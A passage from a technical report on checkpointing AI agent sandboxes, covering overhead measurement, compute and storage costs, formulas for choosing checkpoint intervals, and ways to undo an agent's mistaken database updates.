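Replays also differ in whether they include the time spent waiting for the model's replies. The tests of Crab and PLANARIAN reproduced the recorded waits, so their results apply to models that reply at about the same speed as the recorded one. The TimeTravelContainer tests left out model time, so the reduction from 23.7 to 2.5 hours covers only the time spent running tools. The whole job would speed up by a smaller factor.

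Wu and colleagues' main tests of Crab used only tasks that the agent could solve when nothing went wrong, so they may leave out the runs where checkpoints matter most. A stuck agent may try many commands, leave programs running and use more memory, so its saves could take longer. It is also more likely to need a rollback. These tests don't show how much higher the overhead would be on such runs.

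### Measuring the overhead on another workload

The results depend so much on the model, the host and the tasks that an engineer should measure them again before deploying checkpoints. TideBox, the replay program that Li and colleagues built to test TideSand, provides a useful pattern. It answers the agent's model requests from a recording, but runs every tool call for real in a new sandbox. A similar test could proceed as follows:

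1. Record a representative set of runs, including failures and unusually long tasks. Keep every model request, reply and tool result, with its time. To estimate a 95th percentile, aim for at least 100 tasks, since with 20 it rests on one or two of them.
2. Replay each task several times without checkpoints, on a host with enough processor time and memory reserved for it. TideBox uses five such replays. The spread between them shows how much times vary by chance, and a smaller overhead than that is not a reliable finding.
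3. Compare each tool's output with the recording. If they differ in a way that matters, the recorded replies no longer fit the situation, and that replay should not count.
4. Turn on everything that checkpointing needs, such as the file system, the proxy and the tracking of changed memory, but make no saves. The extra time is the part of D that is present from the start.
5. Add the saves, still without restores. For each one, log when it could have started, when it was complete, and when the model's reply arrived. Note any saves between consecutive tool calls.
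6. Add restores, and time each one until the sandbox completes its first command. For a search, use the real pattern of returns to earlier points.
7. Put the logged times into the formula and compare the total with the measured difference in task time. If the measured difference is clearly larger, the saves are slowing the tools in some way that the logs don't capture, such as through extra page copies or competition for the disk.
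8. Repeat the test with the number of sandboxes planned for each host, and again with more. Compare each result with a run without checkpoints at the same density, because crowding slows tasks by itself. In Crab's test, Claude Code took 107 seconds with 16 sandboxes and 126 with 96 before any checkpoints.
9. Shorten the model waits to between 20% and 60% of their recorded length, to see what a faster model would do to the exposed delay.
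10. Run some tasks with the live model, with and without checkpoints, and compare success rates and numbers of turns as well as times.

Step 5 is worth running separately because saves can change the outcome even if the agent never rolls back. When Guo and colleagues tested PLANARIAN on video games, an agent with saves after each step but no ability to roll back scored higher than one without saves. They suggest that the pauses affected the timing of the game's frames. Any environment that runs in real time, such as a live website or a simulator, could produce the same kind of error.

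## Working out the compute, memory and storage bill

Added seconds are only one item on the bill. Checkpoints also use processor time, hold memory, fill storage and sometimes cross a network. Their cost per task is

C = p_run × T_added + p_cpu × T_cpu + p_mem × M × t + p_store × Σ(b_i × d_i) + p_net × B

- p_run × T_added is the price of running the sandbox for the extra time.
- p_cpu × T_cpu is the processor time for saving and monitoring.
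- p_mem × M × t is the memory M that checkpoints hold for a time t.
- b_i × d_i is the size of checkpoint i multiplied by how long the operator keeps it.
- p_net × B is the price of moving B bytes to another machine.

An operator who owns the hosts pays for every term. A customer of a hosted service pays for processor time and memory through the sandbox price, so the second and third terms matter only if checkpoints require a larger sandbox. The fourth term is the easiest to overlook because it keeps growing after the task ends.

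### List prices in mid-2026

E2B charges by the second for the processors and memory allocated to a running sandbox, whether or not the agent uses them, and charges nothing while the sandbox is paused. Novita AI's *Pricing* lists lower rates, but Novita counts the data of paused sandboxes as storage, with the first 60 GB per account free. AWS charges for computing, snapshot operations and storage, and data transfer. The AWS rates below come from *AWS Lambda MicroVMs pricing vs Northflank* (Adeboye, 2026). Northflank, which published it, competes with AWS, so a buyer should check the rates against AWS's own price list.

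The last column shows the cost of a 117-turn task in a sandbox with two virtual processors (vCPUs) and 2 GiB of memory. The turn count and the median turn time of 3.34 seconds come from the Crab recordings, and together they give a task length of about 6.5 minutes. Some turns are much longer than the median, so real tasks would often cost more.

| Provider and date | vCPU-hour | GiB-hour of memory | Saved data | Example task |
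| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E2B, August 2026 | $0.0504 | $0.0162 | Free while paused | 1.4 cents |
| Novita AI, July 2026 | $0.0353 | $0.0115 | First 60 GB free | 1.0 cent |
| AWS, June 2026 | $0.0997 | $0.0132 (per GB) | $0.08 per GB-month, plus reads and writes | 2.5 cents |

AWS lets a sandbox use up to four times its baseline at busy moments and charges for that use. An agent that mostly waits for its model could therefore rent a smaller baseline and pay less than the amount in the table.

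Storage prices vary less. Northflank lists Daytona's at $0.000108 per GiB-hour in May 2026, which also works out at about $0.08 a month.

### How much data one task leaves behind

The following example combines figures from different agents and tests. The agent's programs use 185 MB of memory, the baseline Wu and colleagues cite. Each turn changes 12.2% of that memory, the average Dong and colleagues measured in their searches. With selective saving, 8% of turns require saving the running programs, as with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench.

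| What the system saves | Data after 117 turns | Storage for 30 days at $0.08 per GB-month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All program memory, every turn | 21.6 GB | $1.73 |
| Changed memory, every turn | 2.6 GB | $0.21 |
| All program memory, in 8% of turns | 1.7 GB | $0.14 |
| Changed memory, in 8% of turns | 0.2 GB or more | $0.02 or more |

The incremental rows are too low because the first save has to be a full one, which adds about 0.16 GB. The last row may also be too low because it counts only one turn's changes in each save. Crab ignores the agent's own process when it decides whether to save, but it does save that process, whose memory may have been changing across a dozen skipped turns. An incremental save could therefore be nearly as large as a full one. With both corrections, the last row is between 0.4 and 1.7 GB.

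File changes are small by comparison. Dong and colleagues measured changes of 0.005% per step, which for a 10 GB disk would add about 0.5 MB per turn, before any write amplification.

An operator who runs 1,000 such tasks a day and keeps every checkpoint for 30 days would store about 650 TB with full saves, at a cost of $52,000 a month. Selective incremental saving would reduce the monthly cost to between $900 and $4,200.

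### The bill beside the model's

With selective saving, E2B's prices for computing and $0.08 per GB-month for storage, the checkpoints for the example task would cost roughly this much:

| Part of the bill | Amount | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Added running time, at 1.9% | 7.4 seconds | 0.03 cents |
| Processor time for saving and monitoring | Up to 18 core-seconds | 0.03 cents |
| Storage for one day | 0.4–1.7 GB | 0.1–0.5 cents |
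| Storage for 30 days | 0.4–1.7 GB | 3–14 cents |

The processor estimate assumes that every save and inspection keeps one core busy throughout. Inspecting 117 turns then takes nearly as much processor time as making the few saves that follow, though neither takes much.

Network charges can exceed the cost of all the computing. An unofficial copy of Vercel's price list from May 2026 gives $0.15 per GB transferred. At that rate, moving one 185 MB program snapshot would cost 2.8 cents, about twice as much as running the sandbox for the whole task. Keeping snapshots on the same host or the same provider's network usually avoids most of this charge, but a crash that destroys the host also destroys any snapshots stored on it.

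Li and colleagues compared sandbox and model costs on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with each model at its maximum effort. The sandbox's processors and memory made up 16.4% of the combined cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna, a much cheaper model. If the same ratios held for the example task, whose sandbox costs 1.4 cents, the model would cost about 7.4 cents with GPT-6 Sol, 2.9 cents with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.5 cents with GPT-6 Luna.

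One of the Crab recordings, in which an agent booted a virtual machine, provides a rough check on the first of these estimates. The run took 434 seconds of sandbox time, worth 1.6 cents, and contained 28,700 tokens of text. At GPT-6 Sol's input price of $2 per million tokens, paying for each token once would cost 5.7 cents. The real charge would be higher, because the harness resends the conversation at every step and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

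The checkpoints cost far less than GPT-6 Sol's tokens if they are deleted after a day, but they could cost more than the tokens and the sandbox together if they are kept for a month. With a model as cheap as GPT-6 Luna, even a day's storage could cost as much as the tokens.

This comparison is likely to become less favourable to checkpoints as token prices fall. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compiled list prices for models that score at least 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The cheapest of these models released in November 2025 costs $4.50 per million tokens, and the cheapest released in July 2026 costs $0.11. Standard cloud computing prices hardly changed over the same period.

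### Memory and disk bandwidth

At E2B's rate, keeping a gigabyte in memory costs roughly 150 times as much as storing it on disk for the same period. If each of DeltaBox's frozen templates uses 22.6 MB of unshared memory (12.2% of 185 MB), it costs about 0.03 cents an hour to keep. Restoring from a template instead of a dump saves 7.4 milliseconds of sandbox time, so the agent would need more than 1,200 restores an hour to recover that cost. Templates therefore make sense when a person is waiting for the result or expensive GPUs are idle until it arrives, but not as a way to reduce the sandbox bill.

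DeltaBox has an optional setting that avoids creating most templates. It checks every part of a command against a list of read-only programs, such as those that search or display files. If every program is on the list and nothing redirects output to a file, DeltaBox records only the command and its parent checkpoint. To return to that point, it restores the nearest full checkpoint and reruns the read-only commands. Commands that qualified accounted for 77% of checkpoints in the searches. Dong and colleagues leave the setting off unless memory is short, because it slows restores.

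Disk bandwidth rarely has its own price, but it limits how many sandboxes can share a host. In the example, saving all program memory every turn writes 55 MB per second for each sandbox. The server in Wu and colleagues' dump test wrote 1.0 to 1.4 GB per second, enough for 18 to 25 such sandboxes. This is consistent with the task times for Claude Code. Full saving left them unchanged with 16 sandboxes and lengthened them by more than a third with 32. The limit depends on the agent, though. With 32 sandboxes, iFlow-cli's tasks took about 14% longer, and SWE-agent's hardly any longer. If disks limit a host to 20 sandboxes when it could otherwise run 96, the host cost per task is nearly five times as high.

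### Deciding what to keep

How long to keep checkpoints should depend on what they are for. Crash recovery requires only the latest complete checkpoint, so the system can delete the previous one as soon as a new one is safely stored. A user who may notice a mistake late needs older checkpoints too, but they can be further apart. For an agent that runs all month, keeping every checkpoint from the last hour, one per hour for a day and one per day for a month would leave several dozen checkpoints instead of many thousands.

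Incremental checkpoints complicate deletion. Suppose checkpoint A is a full 185 MB dump, and B and C each store 22.6 MB of changes since the previous checkpoint. Deleting B would make C useless, because restoring C also requires B's changes.

One remedy is to merge the chain by starting from A, applying the changes in B and then those in C, and writing the result as a new full dump. If a page changed in both B and C, the new dump keeps only the version from C. For a chain of one full dump and ten incremental ones, merging reduces storage from 411 MB to 185 MB and makes restores faster, but the agent can no longer return to the points in between. The merge also has to write 185 MB, and the old files must stay on disk until it finishes.

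Alternatively, the system can make a new full dump at intervals. A full dump every 20 saves would increase storage for the 117-turn example from 2.8 GB to 3.6 GB, but the operator could then delete the oldest 20 checkpoints together without affecting later ones.

A tree search needs a different rule, because it may go back to an old checkpoint it has not used for a long time. Dong and colleagues found that deleting by age or number of visits could trap the search in a loop, in which it keeps choosing a checkpoint that no longer exists and uses up its budget on failed restores. DeltaBox instead deletes checkpoints by reachability:

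1. For each checkpoint, it records the parent, the children and the dump that holds the changes.
2. It marks every checkpoint that the search could still select.
3. It also keeps any dump on which a marked checkpoint depends, even if the search can no longer select that dump's own checkpoint.
4. It frees the templates of unreachable checkpoints and, if disk space is short, deletes their remaining dumps.

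This cleanup runs in the background. Together with skipping read-only steps, it kept memory use flat as the search grew.

### Storing shared data once

Whole-machine snapshots need more storage than the example above. Cortex's *Snapshots, copy-on-write, and the economics of agent sandboxes* describes a sandbox with 16 GiB of memory and a 128 GiB disk. A full snapshot of it could reach 144 GiB, which would cost about $12 a month to store at $0.08 per GB-month.

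Most of that disk is identical in every sandbox that starts from the same image. Cortex therefore divides the disk into 16 MiB chunks and names each one by a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Identical chunks get the same hash, so the system stores them only once. It doesn't store empty chunks. A snapshot of the disk is a list of hashes plus any new chunks, and a session that changes 20 chunks adds at most 320 MiB. But changing even one byte creates a new 16 MiB chunk, so 20 small edits scattered across the disk could add the full 320 MiB.

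Cortex stores memory the same way, in 512 KiB chunks, and lets running sandboxes share unchanged pages. In a test with three sandboxes, sharing reduced their combined memory to 35% of what they would have used separately, close to the ideal of 33%.

Starting images take up space too. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate images for thousands of software tasks may need up to 6 TB, while its single shared image needs about 1.1 GB. Using the shared image would reduce the monthly storage bill from $480 to about 9 cents. But the agent has to install missing packages during the task, and each installation takes time and makes the next file snapshot larger.

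### Suspending idle sandboxes

A checkpoint saves money if it lets the operator switch off an idle sandbox. The example sandbox costs 13 cents an hour at E2B. Leaving it on for 16 hours until its user returns would cost $2.13, about 150 times the price of the task, whereas pausing it would cost nothing.

At E2B's documented speeds, pausing a 2 GiB sandbox takes about 8 seconds and resuming it takes 1. If E2B bills for those seconds, pausing saves money only if the agent waits longer than about 9 seconds. Waiting for a person usually takes longer than that, but an ordinary 3-second model reply doesn't.

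Providers differ in how long they let a sandbox stay suspended. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely. AWS limits each MicroVM to 8 hours in total, including suspended time, so an agent that waits overnight must store its work elsewhere.

Operators with their own hosts save money only if they can switch a host off. In an example from Cortex, 18 sessions, only six of them active, occupy three hosts that cost $0.80 an hour each. Suspending the 12 inactive sessions and moving the six active ones onto one host would free the other two hosts and cut the bill by two thirds.

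### Running on interruptible machines

Cloud providers sell spare machines at a discount but may take them back at short notice. In Crab's test, up to five interruptions per task added at most 3.01% to the median task time and 7.30% to the 95th percentile. Even a task that takes 7.3% longer is cheaper to run if the discount exceeds about 7%.

Without checkpoints, an interrupted task has to start over. In the crash tests, one restart made tasks take up to 1.67 times as long, so in the worst case the discount would have to exceed 40% to cover the extra sandbox time. If the model's replies weren't saved, a restart also repeats the model calls, and the machine discount doesn't apply to those. Repeating half the calls in the example task with GPT-6 Sol would cost 3.7 cents, more than twice the price of the sandbox.

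The test may understate how hard it is to empty a whole machine. Wu and colleagues interrupted sandboxes at random times, but a provider that takes back a host interrupts all its sandboxes together. At the test network disk's peak speed of 500 MB per second, saving 185 MB for each of 96 sandboxes would take about 36 seconds. Saving 1 GB for each would take more than three minutes, longer than the two minutes' notice AWS gives. An operator using machines that can be taken back has to limit the sandbox memory on each host or save most of it in advance.

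### Packing more sandboxes onto a host

Most sandboxes use their full allocation only in short bursts. When Li and colleagues reserved full resources for every sandbox in a set of scientific tasks, the host's processors were busy only 23% of the time on average, and its memory was never more than a fifth full. TideSand admits more sandboxes than the host could serve if all were busy at once, and uses checkpoints as a safeguard against surges:

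1. It predicts how much processor capacity a tool call will need from the highest peak in the sandbox's last three calls. If the prediction is at least half the sandbox's limit, it reserves the whole limit.
2. It holds back the model's reply until the call fits within 70% of the host's processors.
3. If processor use or memory traffic still stays above 85% of capacity for three seconds, it rolls back the checkpointed calls that have most exceeded their reservations and runs them again when there is room.

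TideSand completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tool calls per host-hour as strict reservation, which implies that the host cost per call was 74% to 90% lower. The checkpoints added little overhead because TideSand made few of them, kept the copies in memory, and discarded them when the call ended.

Checkpoints account for only part of the savings. When Li and colleagues tested the mechanisms separately, rollback alone did only slightly better than ordinary overbooking. Holding calls back preserved their timing nearly as well as the full system did, but fewer calls were completed. Customers may not see the savings, because a service that bills for allocated resources charges the same however tightly it packs its hosts.

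### Copies for training

In reinforcement learning, GPUs may stand idle at each training step while the system creates the sandboxes. Dong and colleagues' published figures for 64 attempts imply roughly the following times per step:

| System | Creating 64 sandboxes | Whole step | Share of time GPUs are busy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeltaBox | 0.4 s | 8.2 s | 96% |
| E2B, self-hosted | 3.8 s | 11.6 s | 67% |
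| CubeSandbox | 8.9 s | 16.7 s | 47% |

Each step needs 43% more GPU time with E2B than with DeltaBox, and about twice as much with CubeSandbox as with DeltaBox. DeltaBox is faster because it wakes one template, forks all the copies from it together, and gives each copy a private file layer prepared in advance.

The advantage depends heavily on how long the attempts last. The table's figures imply that the model generates them in only about 3.3 seconds, far less than a typical agent task takes. If each attempt took 107 seconds, like the median Claude Code task in Crab's test, and sandbox creation times stayed the same, the GPUs would be busy 97% of the time with E2B and 93% with CubeSandbox. Fast forks therefore save much less on long tasks. The GPUs are also more likely to stand idle during long tasks while tools run, which the formula doesn't count.

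Some training systems avoid the wait by generating new attempts while the GPUs update the model. The attempts then come from an older version of the model, and slow sandboxes make them older still. The number of versions by which they lag is

S = (T_sandbox + T_gen) / T_train

Dong and colleagues aimed for a lag of less than one version. With 64 attempts per step, the lag was 0.81 versions for DeltaBox, 1.58 for E2B and 2.71 for CubeSandbox. With 16 attempts, training steps were so short that all three missed the target.

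Checkpoints can save more when attempts branch from the middle of a task. Suppose four attempts of 100 turns share their first 60. Run separately, they take 400 turns. If the system saves the environment after turn 60 and forks it, they take 60 + 4 × 40 = 220 turns, or 45% fewer. Wu and colleagues measured a similar reduction of 40% to 64% in tokens. Unlike the saving from faster sandbox creation, this one doesn't shrink as tasks get longer, because the system avoids repeating more model calls when the shared beginning is longer.

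## Choosing how often to save

A formula from 1974 balances the time spent saving checkpoints against the work that a rollback discards. It is a useful starting point for agents, although several of its assumptions don't hold for them.

### The classic rule

The rule needs two numbers. C is the exposed delay of one save, and M is the average time between rollbacks. If the system saves every T seconds, it loses this much per second of work:

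- C/T to saving, because each interval contains one save.
- T/(2M) to repeated work. A rollback happens once every M seconds on average. It can come at any point in an interval, so on average it discards half of one.

The total is C/T + T/(2M). To find the lowest value, set the derivative with respect to T to zero:

−C/T² + 1/(2M) = 0, so T = √(2CM)

At this interval, an agent loses as much time to repeated work as to saving, so one that loses more time to repeated work should save more often.

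Young (1974) derived the rule for jobs on a mainframe in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. His installation failed about once every 14.7 hours of running time and took 15 seconds to save, so the rule gave an interval of 21 minutes between saves.

Agents work on a much shorter scale. Suppose an agent rolls back once every 30 minutes, so M is 1,800 seconds:

| Exposed delay per save | Best interval | Turns of 3.34 s | Time lost |
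| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 60 s | About 18 | 3.3% |
| 0.1 s | 19 s | About 6 | 1.1% |
| 0.01 s | 6 s | About 2 | 0.3% |

The interval doesn't have to be exact. With a one-second delay, saving every 30 or 120 seconds raises the loss only from 3.3% to 4.2%. Saving every turn would raise it to 30%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), which analyses the training of a language model on 504 GPUs, gives a similar result in practice. In one phase, the interval was 1.4 times the optimum, and the total loss was 1.82% instead of 1.72%. A rough estimate of M is good enough, because an estimate four times too high only doubles the interval.

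Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, included the restart time, R. His simpler formula for the interval is √(2C(M + R)). When he also allowed for failures during a restart, the optimum interval no longer depended on R. A slow restore makes each rollback take longer, but it isn't a reason to save more often.

Daly's full formula changes the 60-second interval above to 59.3 seconds, which makes no practical difference. The correction matters when saves are long compared with the time between failures. In a simulation with five-minute saves and a failure every 15 minutes, the simple model did not work at all.

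### When saving causes no delay

C includes only the time the agent has to wait for a save. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) defines it the same way for large computing systems, where most of a save runs in the background. If every save finishes while the agent is waiting for the model, C is zero and the rule gives an interval of zero, which means saving at every opportunity.

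Storage and disk bandwidth then limit how often an agent should save. Young assumed that cost was proportional to machine time, so an engineer can convert other costs into seconds and include them. In the example task from the previous section, the sandbox and GPT-6 Sol together cost about 0.023 cents per second. Keeping one 185 MB program snapshot for 30 days costs about 1.5 cents, the same as 65 seconds of work. With C = 65 seconds, the best interval is about eight minutes, which is longer than the whole task. If the operator deletes snapshots after a day, the best interval is about a minute and a half.

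### Mistakes that nobody notices at once

Young assumed that the operator notices a failure almost immediately. This is reasonable for a crash, but an agent may work for many turns before anyone sees that it deleted the wrong file.

Suppose the average delay before someone notices an error is L. Each rollback then discards L seconds of work as well as half an interval, and the total loss becomes C/T + (T/2 + L)/M. L/M doesn't contain T, so the best interval stays the same. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) reaches the same conclusion, provided that the time between errors is much longer than the time it takes to detect them.

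An agent that saves more often has to keep more checkpoints. If the web shop agent saves every 60 seconds and notices a wrong price after two minutes, the two latest checkpoints already contain the mistake, so it needs a third to roll back to. If it saves every six seconds, it needs about 21.

The delay in noticing a mistake can also matter more than the interval between saves. With M at 1,800 seconds, noticing each mistake two minutes late loses 6.7% of the agent's time, twice the combined loss from saving every 60 seconds and repeating half an interval after each mistake. Running the project's tests more often could then help more than saving more often.

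Checks also take time, so they have their own best interval. Suppose the agent checks its work every k turns, saves if the check passes, and otherwise returns to the last checkpoint. If a check takes as long as c turns and each turn goes wrong with a small probability β, the time lost per turn is about c/k + kβ turns, which is lowest at k = √(c/β). A failed check discards the whole segment, so the second term has no factor of one half. If a check takes as long as two turns and 2% of turns go wrong, the agent should check every ten turns.

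*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo et al., 2026) derives a rule of this type and tests it on GPT-6 Astra. Its forecasts identified the best interval at every level of checking overhead tested. The paper also compares saving policies, using a program to check each segment. Many agent tasks have no such program, and a mistake that passes the check goes into the next checkpoint.

### Work that doesn't repeat itself

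The classic rule also assumes that redoing a minute of lost work takes a minute. This may not hold if the harness has to call the model again, because the model may take different steps.

Akewar and Ranjan (2026), in *RippleCP*, measured the difference on 12 SWE-bench tasks with Codex and GPT-5.4. At two points in each task, they compared a run that saved a checkpoint with one that didn't. They stopped both at the next step to simulate a crash and let the live agent recover. These are the averages for the ten tasks the agent solved:

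| Checkpoint | Work it protected | Time it saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The first one | 156.5 s | 100.0 s |
| A second one, one step later | 41.8 s | −1.1 s |

The first checkpoint also avoided about 389,000 tokens of repeated work. The second shortened recovery by about three seconds, less than the 4.4 seconds it took to make. After restoring either checkpoint, the agent worked out the rest of the solution again instead of retracing its earlier steps, and this took about as long from either point.

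Akewar and Ranjan recommend saving once, at the first safe opportunity. This advice probably doesn't apply to long tasks. Their runs had only three or four steps, some with dozens of tool calls, and the first step contained 74% of the work. An agent that takes 117 short turns has many more points at which it could lose something valuable.

The result suggests that the classic rule overestimates the value of a checkpoint. If repeating work generally took 64% as long as the original work, as it did for the first checkpoint, the best interval in the earlier example would be 75 seconds instead of 60.

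### When a few commands carry most of the risk

Young treated failures as random but noted that they cluster in practice, because people wrongly think they have fixed the cause. An agent's mistakes are even less evenly spread. Listing a folder is almost harmless, but changing the structure of a database can ruin an hour's work.

An extra save before a command is worthwhile if the chance p of having to undo the command, multiplied by the unsaved work W, exceeds the save's delay C. With a one-second delay and a save every 60 seconds, unsaved work averages 30 seconds, so the extra save is worthwhile if p is above about 3%. With a delay of 0.01 seconds and a save every six seconds, the threshold is about 0.3%.

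The calculation holds only if the agent can redo whatever it loses. If a command might delete a user's only copy of a file, the harness should save first, even when the chance of deletion is tiny.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Belayer*, use a similar comparison to protect training runs against crashes. After each step, their system estimates three things:

1. The chance that the sandbox will crash during a step.
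2. The time it would take to regenerate all the work since the last checkpoint.
3. The expected exposed delay, based on how long the save should take and how much longer the model is likely to need for its reply.

The system saves if the chance of a crash multiplied by the seconds of unprotected work is at least as large as the average delay a save would cause the agent, unless the host is busy. For example, if the chance of a crash is 0.5% and 200 seconds of work are unprotected, the expected benefit of saving is one second, so the system makes a save that would delay the agent by an average of 0.1 seconds. With only ten seconds of unprotected work, the expected benefit is 0.05 seconds, so the system waits.

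This rule adapts to changes in load, whereas Young's rule assumes that every save takes equally long. But it counts only the risk in one step, although a checkpoint also protects later steps. In the earlier example with a one-second exposed delay, it would wait until about 540 seconds of work were at risk and lose around 15% of the agent's time, compared with 3.3% under Young's rule. The problem largely disappears when most of the save happens while the agent waits for the model, which is the case Zhou and colleagues designed the rule for. In their tests, recovery from sandbox failures was 1.5 to 3.5 times faster than with the baseline.

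### Comparing the policies

A harness can use several methods to decide when to save. The numbers below are for a 117-turn task in which 13% of turns change files or programs, as with Claude Code on Terminal-Bench.

| When to save | Saves per task | Works best when | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every turn | 117 | Saves fit into the model wait and the host isn't crowded | Most saves store nothing new |
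| When state has changed | About 15 | The system can detect changes reliably | Some agents change something in most turns |
| Every 60 seconds | 6 | Crashes come at random | A harmful command may run just before the next save |
| Before risky commands | Varies | The harness can recognise the risk | Harmful commands can look harmless |
| At milestones, such as passing tests | Usually few | A person will choose where to return | A long stretch may have no milestone |
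| When the agent asks | Varies | The agent knows it is about to experiment | The agent may not foresee its mistakes |

Saving every turn can use a lot of resources even if the system saves only the conversation. *Held While Waiting* (2026), a study of what agents occupy on hosted services, points out that LangGraph writes the whole message history again after every step. If all turns are equally long, 117 turns produce 1 + 2 + … + 117 = 6,903 turns' worth of data, 59 times the size of the final conversation. On services that stop the program between requests, each write must also cross a network while the agent waits.

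Saving whenever state has changed is the best default if the system can detect changes and most saves finish while the agent is waiting for the model. The latest checkpoint then already matches the current state, so a risky command needs its own save only when it follows another tool call in the same turn. If saves are slow, a fixed interval with extra saves before risky commands is better. Milestones are most useful for deciding which checkpoints to keep and how to name them, since "all tests pass" is more informative to a user than a time of day.

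Relying on the agent's judgement alone is riskier. In *RippleCP*, the agent rated how important each step was, not how useful a checkpoint would be. Steps it rated higher tended to have less valuable first checkpoints (correlation −0.58), though with ten tasks this could be chance. The number of tool calls predicted the first checkpoint's value much better (correlation 0.85). Neither measure reliably predicted the value of a second checkpoint.

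There is little direct evidence on which policy works best. Akewar and Ranjan describe a test that would compare most of these policies with equal numbers of checkpoints, but they haven't run it.

### What a rollback tool gives the agent

Besides protecting work, a checkpoint may save an agent that can request a rollback from having to clean up after its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues estimated this saving for two recorded runs, which show why it varies so much.

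In the first run, the agent had to start a virtual machine with a program called QEMU. It spent 17 of its 52 steps and half its tokens undoing earlier attempts. About three minutes of this went to a QEMU process that it couldn't stop. Rollback would have shortened the run from 434 to 307 seconds.

In the second run, the agent sorted 17 financial documents into folders. Its first three sorting scripts were wrong, and each time it had to move the files back before trying again. Rollback would have cut token use by 36% but time by only 3%, from 918 to 891 seconds, because moving files is quick and the agent spent most of its time working out what had gone wrong.

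These estimates come from edited recordings, so they assume the agent would have recognised each mistake at the same moment and chosen the right checkpoint. A real agent might use time and tokens choosing a checkpoint, or roll back when a small repair would have been faster.

Guo and colleagues tested live agents with rollback on three video games. Their system, PLANARIAN, took a snapshot between moves. When a game ended, such as when the character died, the model read a list describing each snapshot and what had happened after it. It then returned to one of them or started again. Within 100 steps, the agent scored 15 times as much as an agent without snapshots in Mario, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified version of Minecraft.

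Some of that gain may come from the pauses for saving, which can change a game's timing. The control agent, which took snapshots but couldn't roll back, scored higher than the agent without snapshots but lower than the one with rollback. Rollback itself therefore helped, but the figures of 15 and 1.4 overstate its effect.

Rollback also suits games like Mario. An agent with a snapshot can retry from just before the obstacle that killed it, without the usual replay of the level to get back there. A coding agent can often fix a mistake without returning to an earlier state, so it gains less from rollback. Rollback should help it most when setup takes a long time and a failed attempt is hard to clean up, as in the QEMU run.

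## Undoing changes in databases

Rolling back a sandbox doesn't undo changes to a remote database, so the harness has to undo them another way. Suppose the owner of the web shop asks the agent to give a 10% discount to customers in one town. At 10:00 the agent runs the update but omits the condition that limits it to that town, so it changes all 10,000 customer rows. At 10:05 one customer corrects her delivery address and another places an order. At 10:10 the owner notices the wrong discounts.

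The table compares four ways to restore the old discounts, assuming a 50 GB database with customer rows of about 1 KB each.

| Method | Time to prepare | Time to undo | Extra storage | Other users' changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open transaction | None | Almost none | About 10 MB, plus old rows that the database can't clean up | Changes to the same rows have to wait |
| Branch of the database | Under a second in the fastest systems | Almost none | Only what the agent changes | Continue on the original |
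| Log of old row values | Extra work with each change | Roughly as long as the update | About 10 MB | Later changes to the same rows may disappear |
| Restore to a point in time | A full backup, then continuous logging | Minutes or longer | 50 GB plus the log | Everything after 10:00 disappears unless someone copies it back |

A transaction or a branch helps only while the agent's change is still separate from the live data. A log or a backup can also reverse a change that is already live, but only if someone set it up beforehand. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without preparation, none of the four could undo a mass update after it had been committed (made permanent).

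Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and ClickHouse can restore a dropped table for 480 seconds by default, but neither feature reverses an update. Limiting the agent's permissions doesn't help much, because the agent needs permission to update rows. The permissions that database vendors recommend stopped none of the scripted mass updates. A filter that rejects updates without a condition stopped all of them, but the same researchers wrote both the filter and the mistakes in the same week.

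### Rolling back an open transaction

A transaction is a group of statements that the database applies completely or not at all. Until the agent commits, other users still see the old discounts. The harness could use one like this:

1. It opens a transaction and runs the agent's update.
2. The database reports that 10,000 rows changed.
3. The harness compares this with the number of customers in the town, say 300.
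4. The numbers don't match, so the harness rolls the transaction back.

In PostgreSQL the rollback takes almost no time, because the old versions of the rows are still in the table. If the harness makes the comparison itself, the transaction lasts little longer than the update. But if the model has to check the result, the transaction stays open for at least as long as the model takes to reply. To undo the mistake at 10:10, the harness would have had to keep the transaction open for ten minutes.

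The changed rows stay locked until the transaction ends, so the customer who corrects her address at 10:05 has to wait. The new order isn't held up because it goes into a different table. Even 20 turns of 3.34 seconds each would block the customer for more than a minute, and the shop's website would probably show an error before then.

An open transaction also occupies a connection. According to *All Your GUCs in a Row*, a series of articles on PostgreSQL's settings, an idle connection uses a connection slot, a server process and some memory. That is little for one agent, but PostgreSQL accepts only 100 connections by default. Programs often share a few connections among many users, but they can't share a connection during a transaction. If 96 agents each held a transaction open while waiting for the model, the shop's customers would have almost no connections left.

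A transaction can affect storage even after it ends. PostgreSQL's *Routine Vacuuming* explains that an update leaves the old version of a row in place for other transactions that may still need it. A background process called autovacuum removes old versions once no transaction can see them. One open transaction can delay this cleanup even for rows that other users have changed. If the shop makes 20 updates a second and the agent waits 16 hours for its user with its transaction open, about 1.15 million old row versions could build up, taking up 1.2 GB.

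Ordinary vacuuming then lets new rows reuse the space but usually doesn't return it to the operating system. To shrink the table, an administrator has to rewrite it, which blocks all other use of the table and temporarily needs disk space for a second copy.

PostgreSQL can end a session that sits idle inside a transaction, but this limit is off by default, according to postgresqlco.nf's reference page *idle_in_transaction_session_timeout*. The page recommends a limit of at most an hour, or as little as a minute if the operator knows the workload well. The timer restarts after each command, as *All Your GUCs in a Row* explains, so an agent that sends a query every few seconds would never reach the limit. PostgreSQL 17 added a separate limit on the total length of a transaction. Both limits roll back the agent's correct changes along with its mistakes, so the harness has to tell the model what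 happened.

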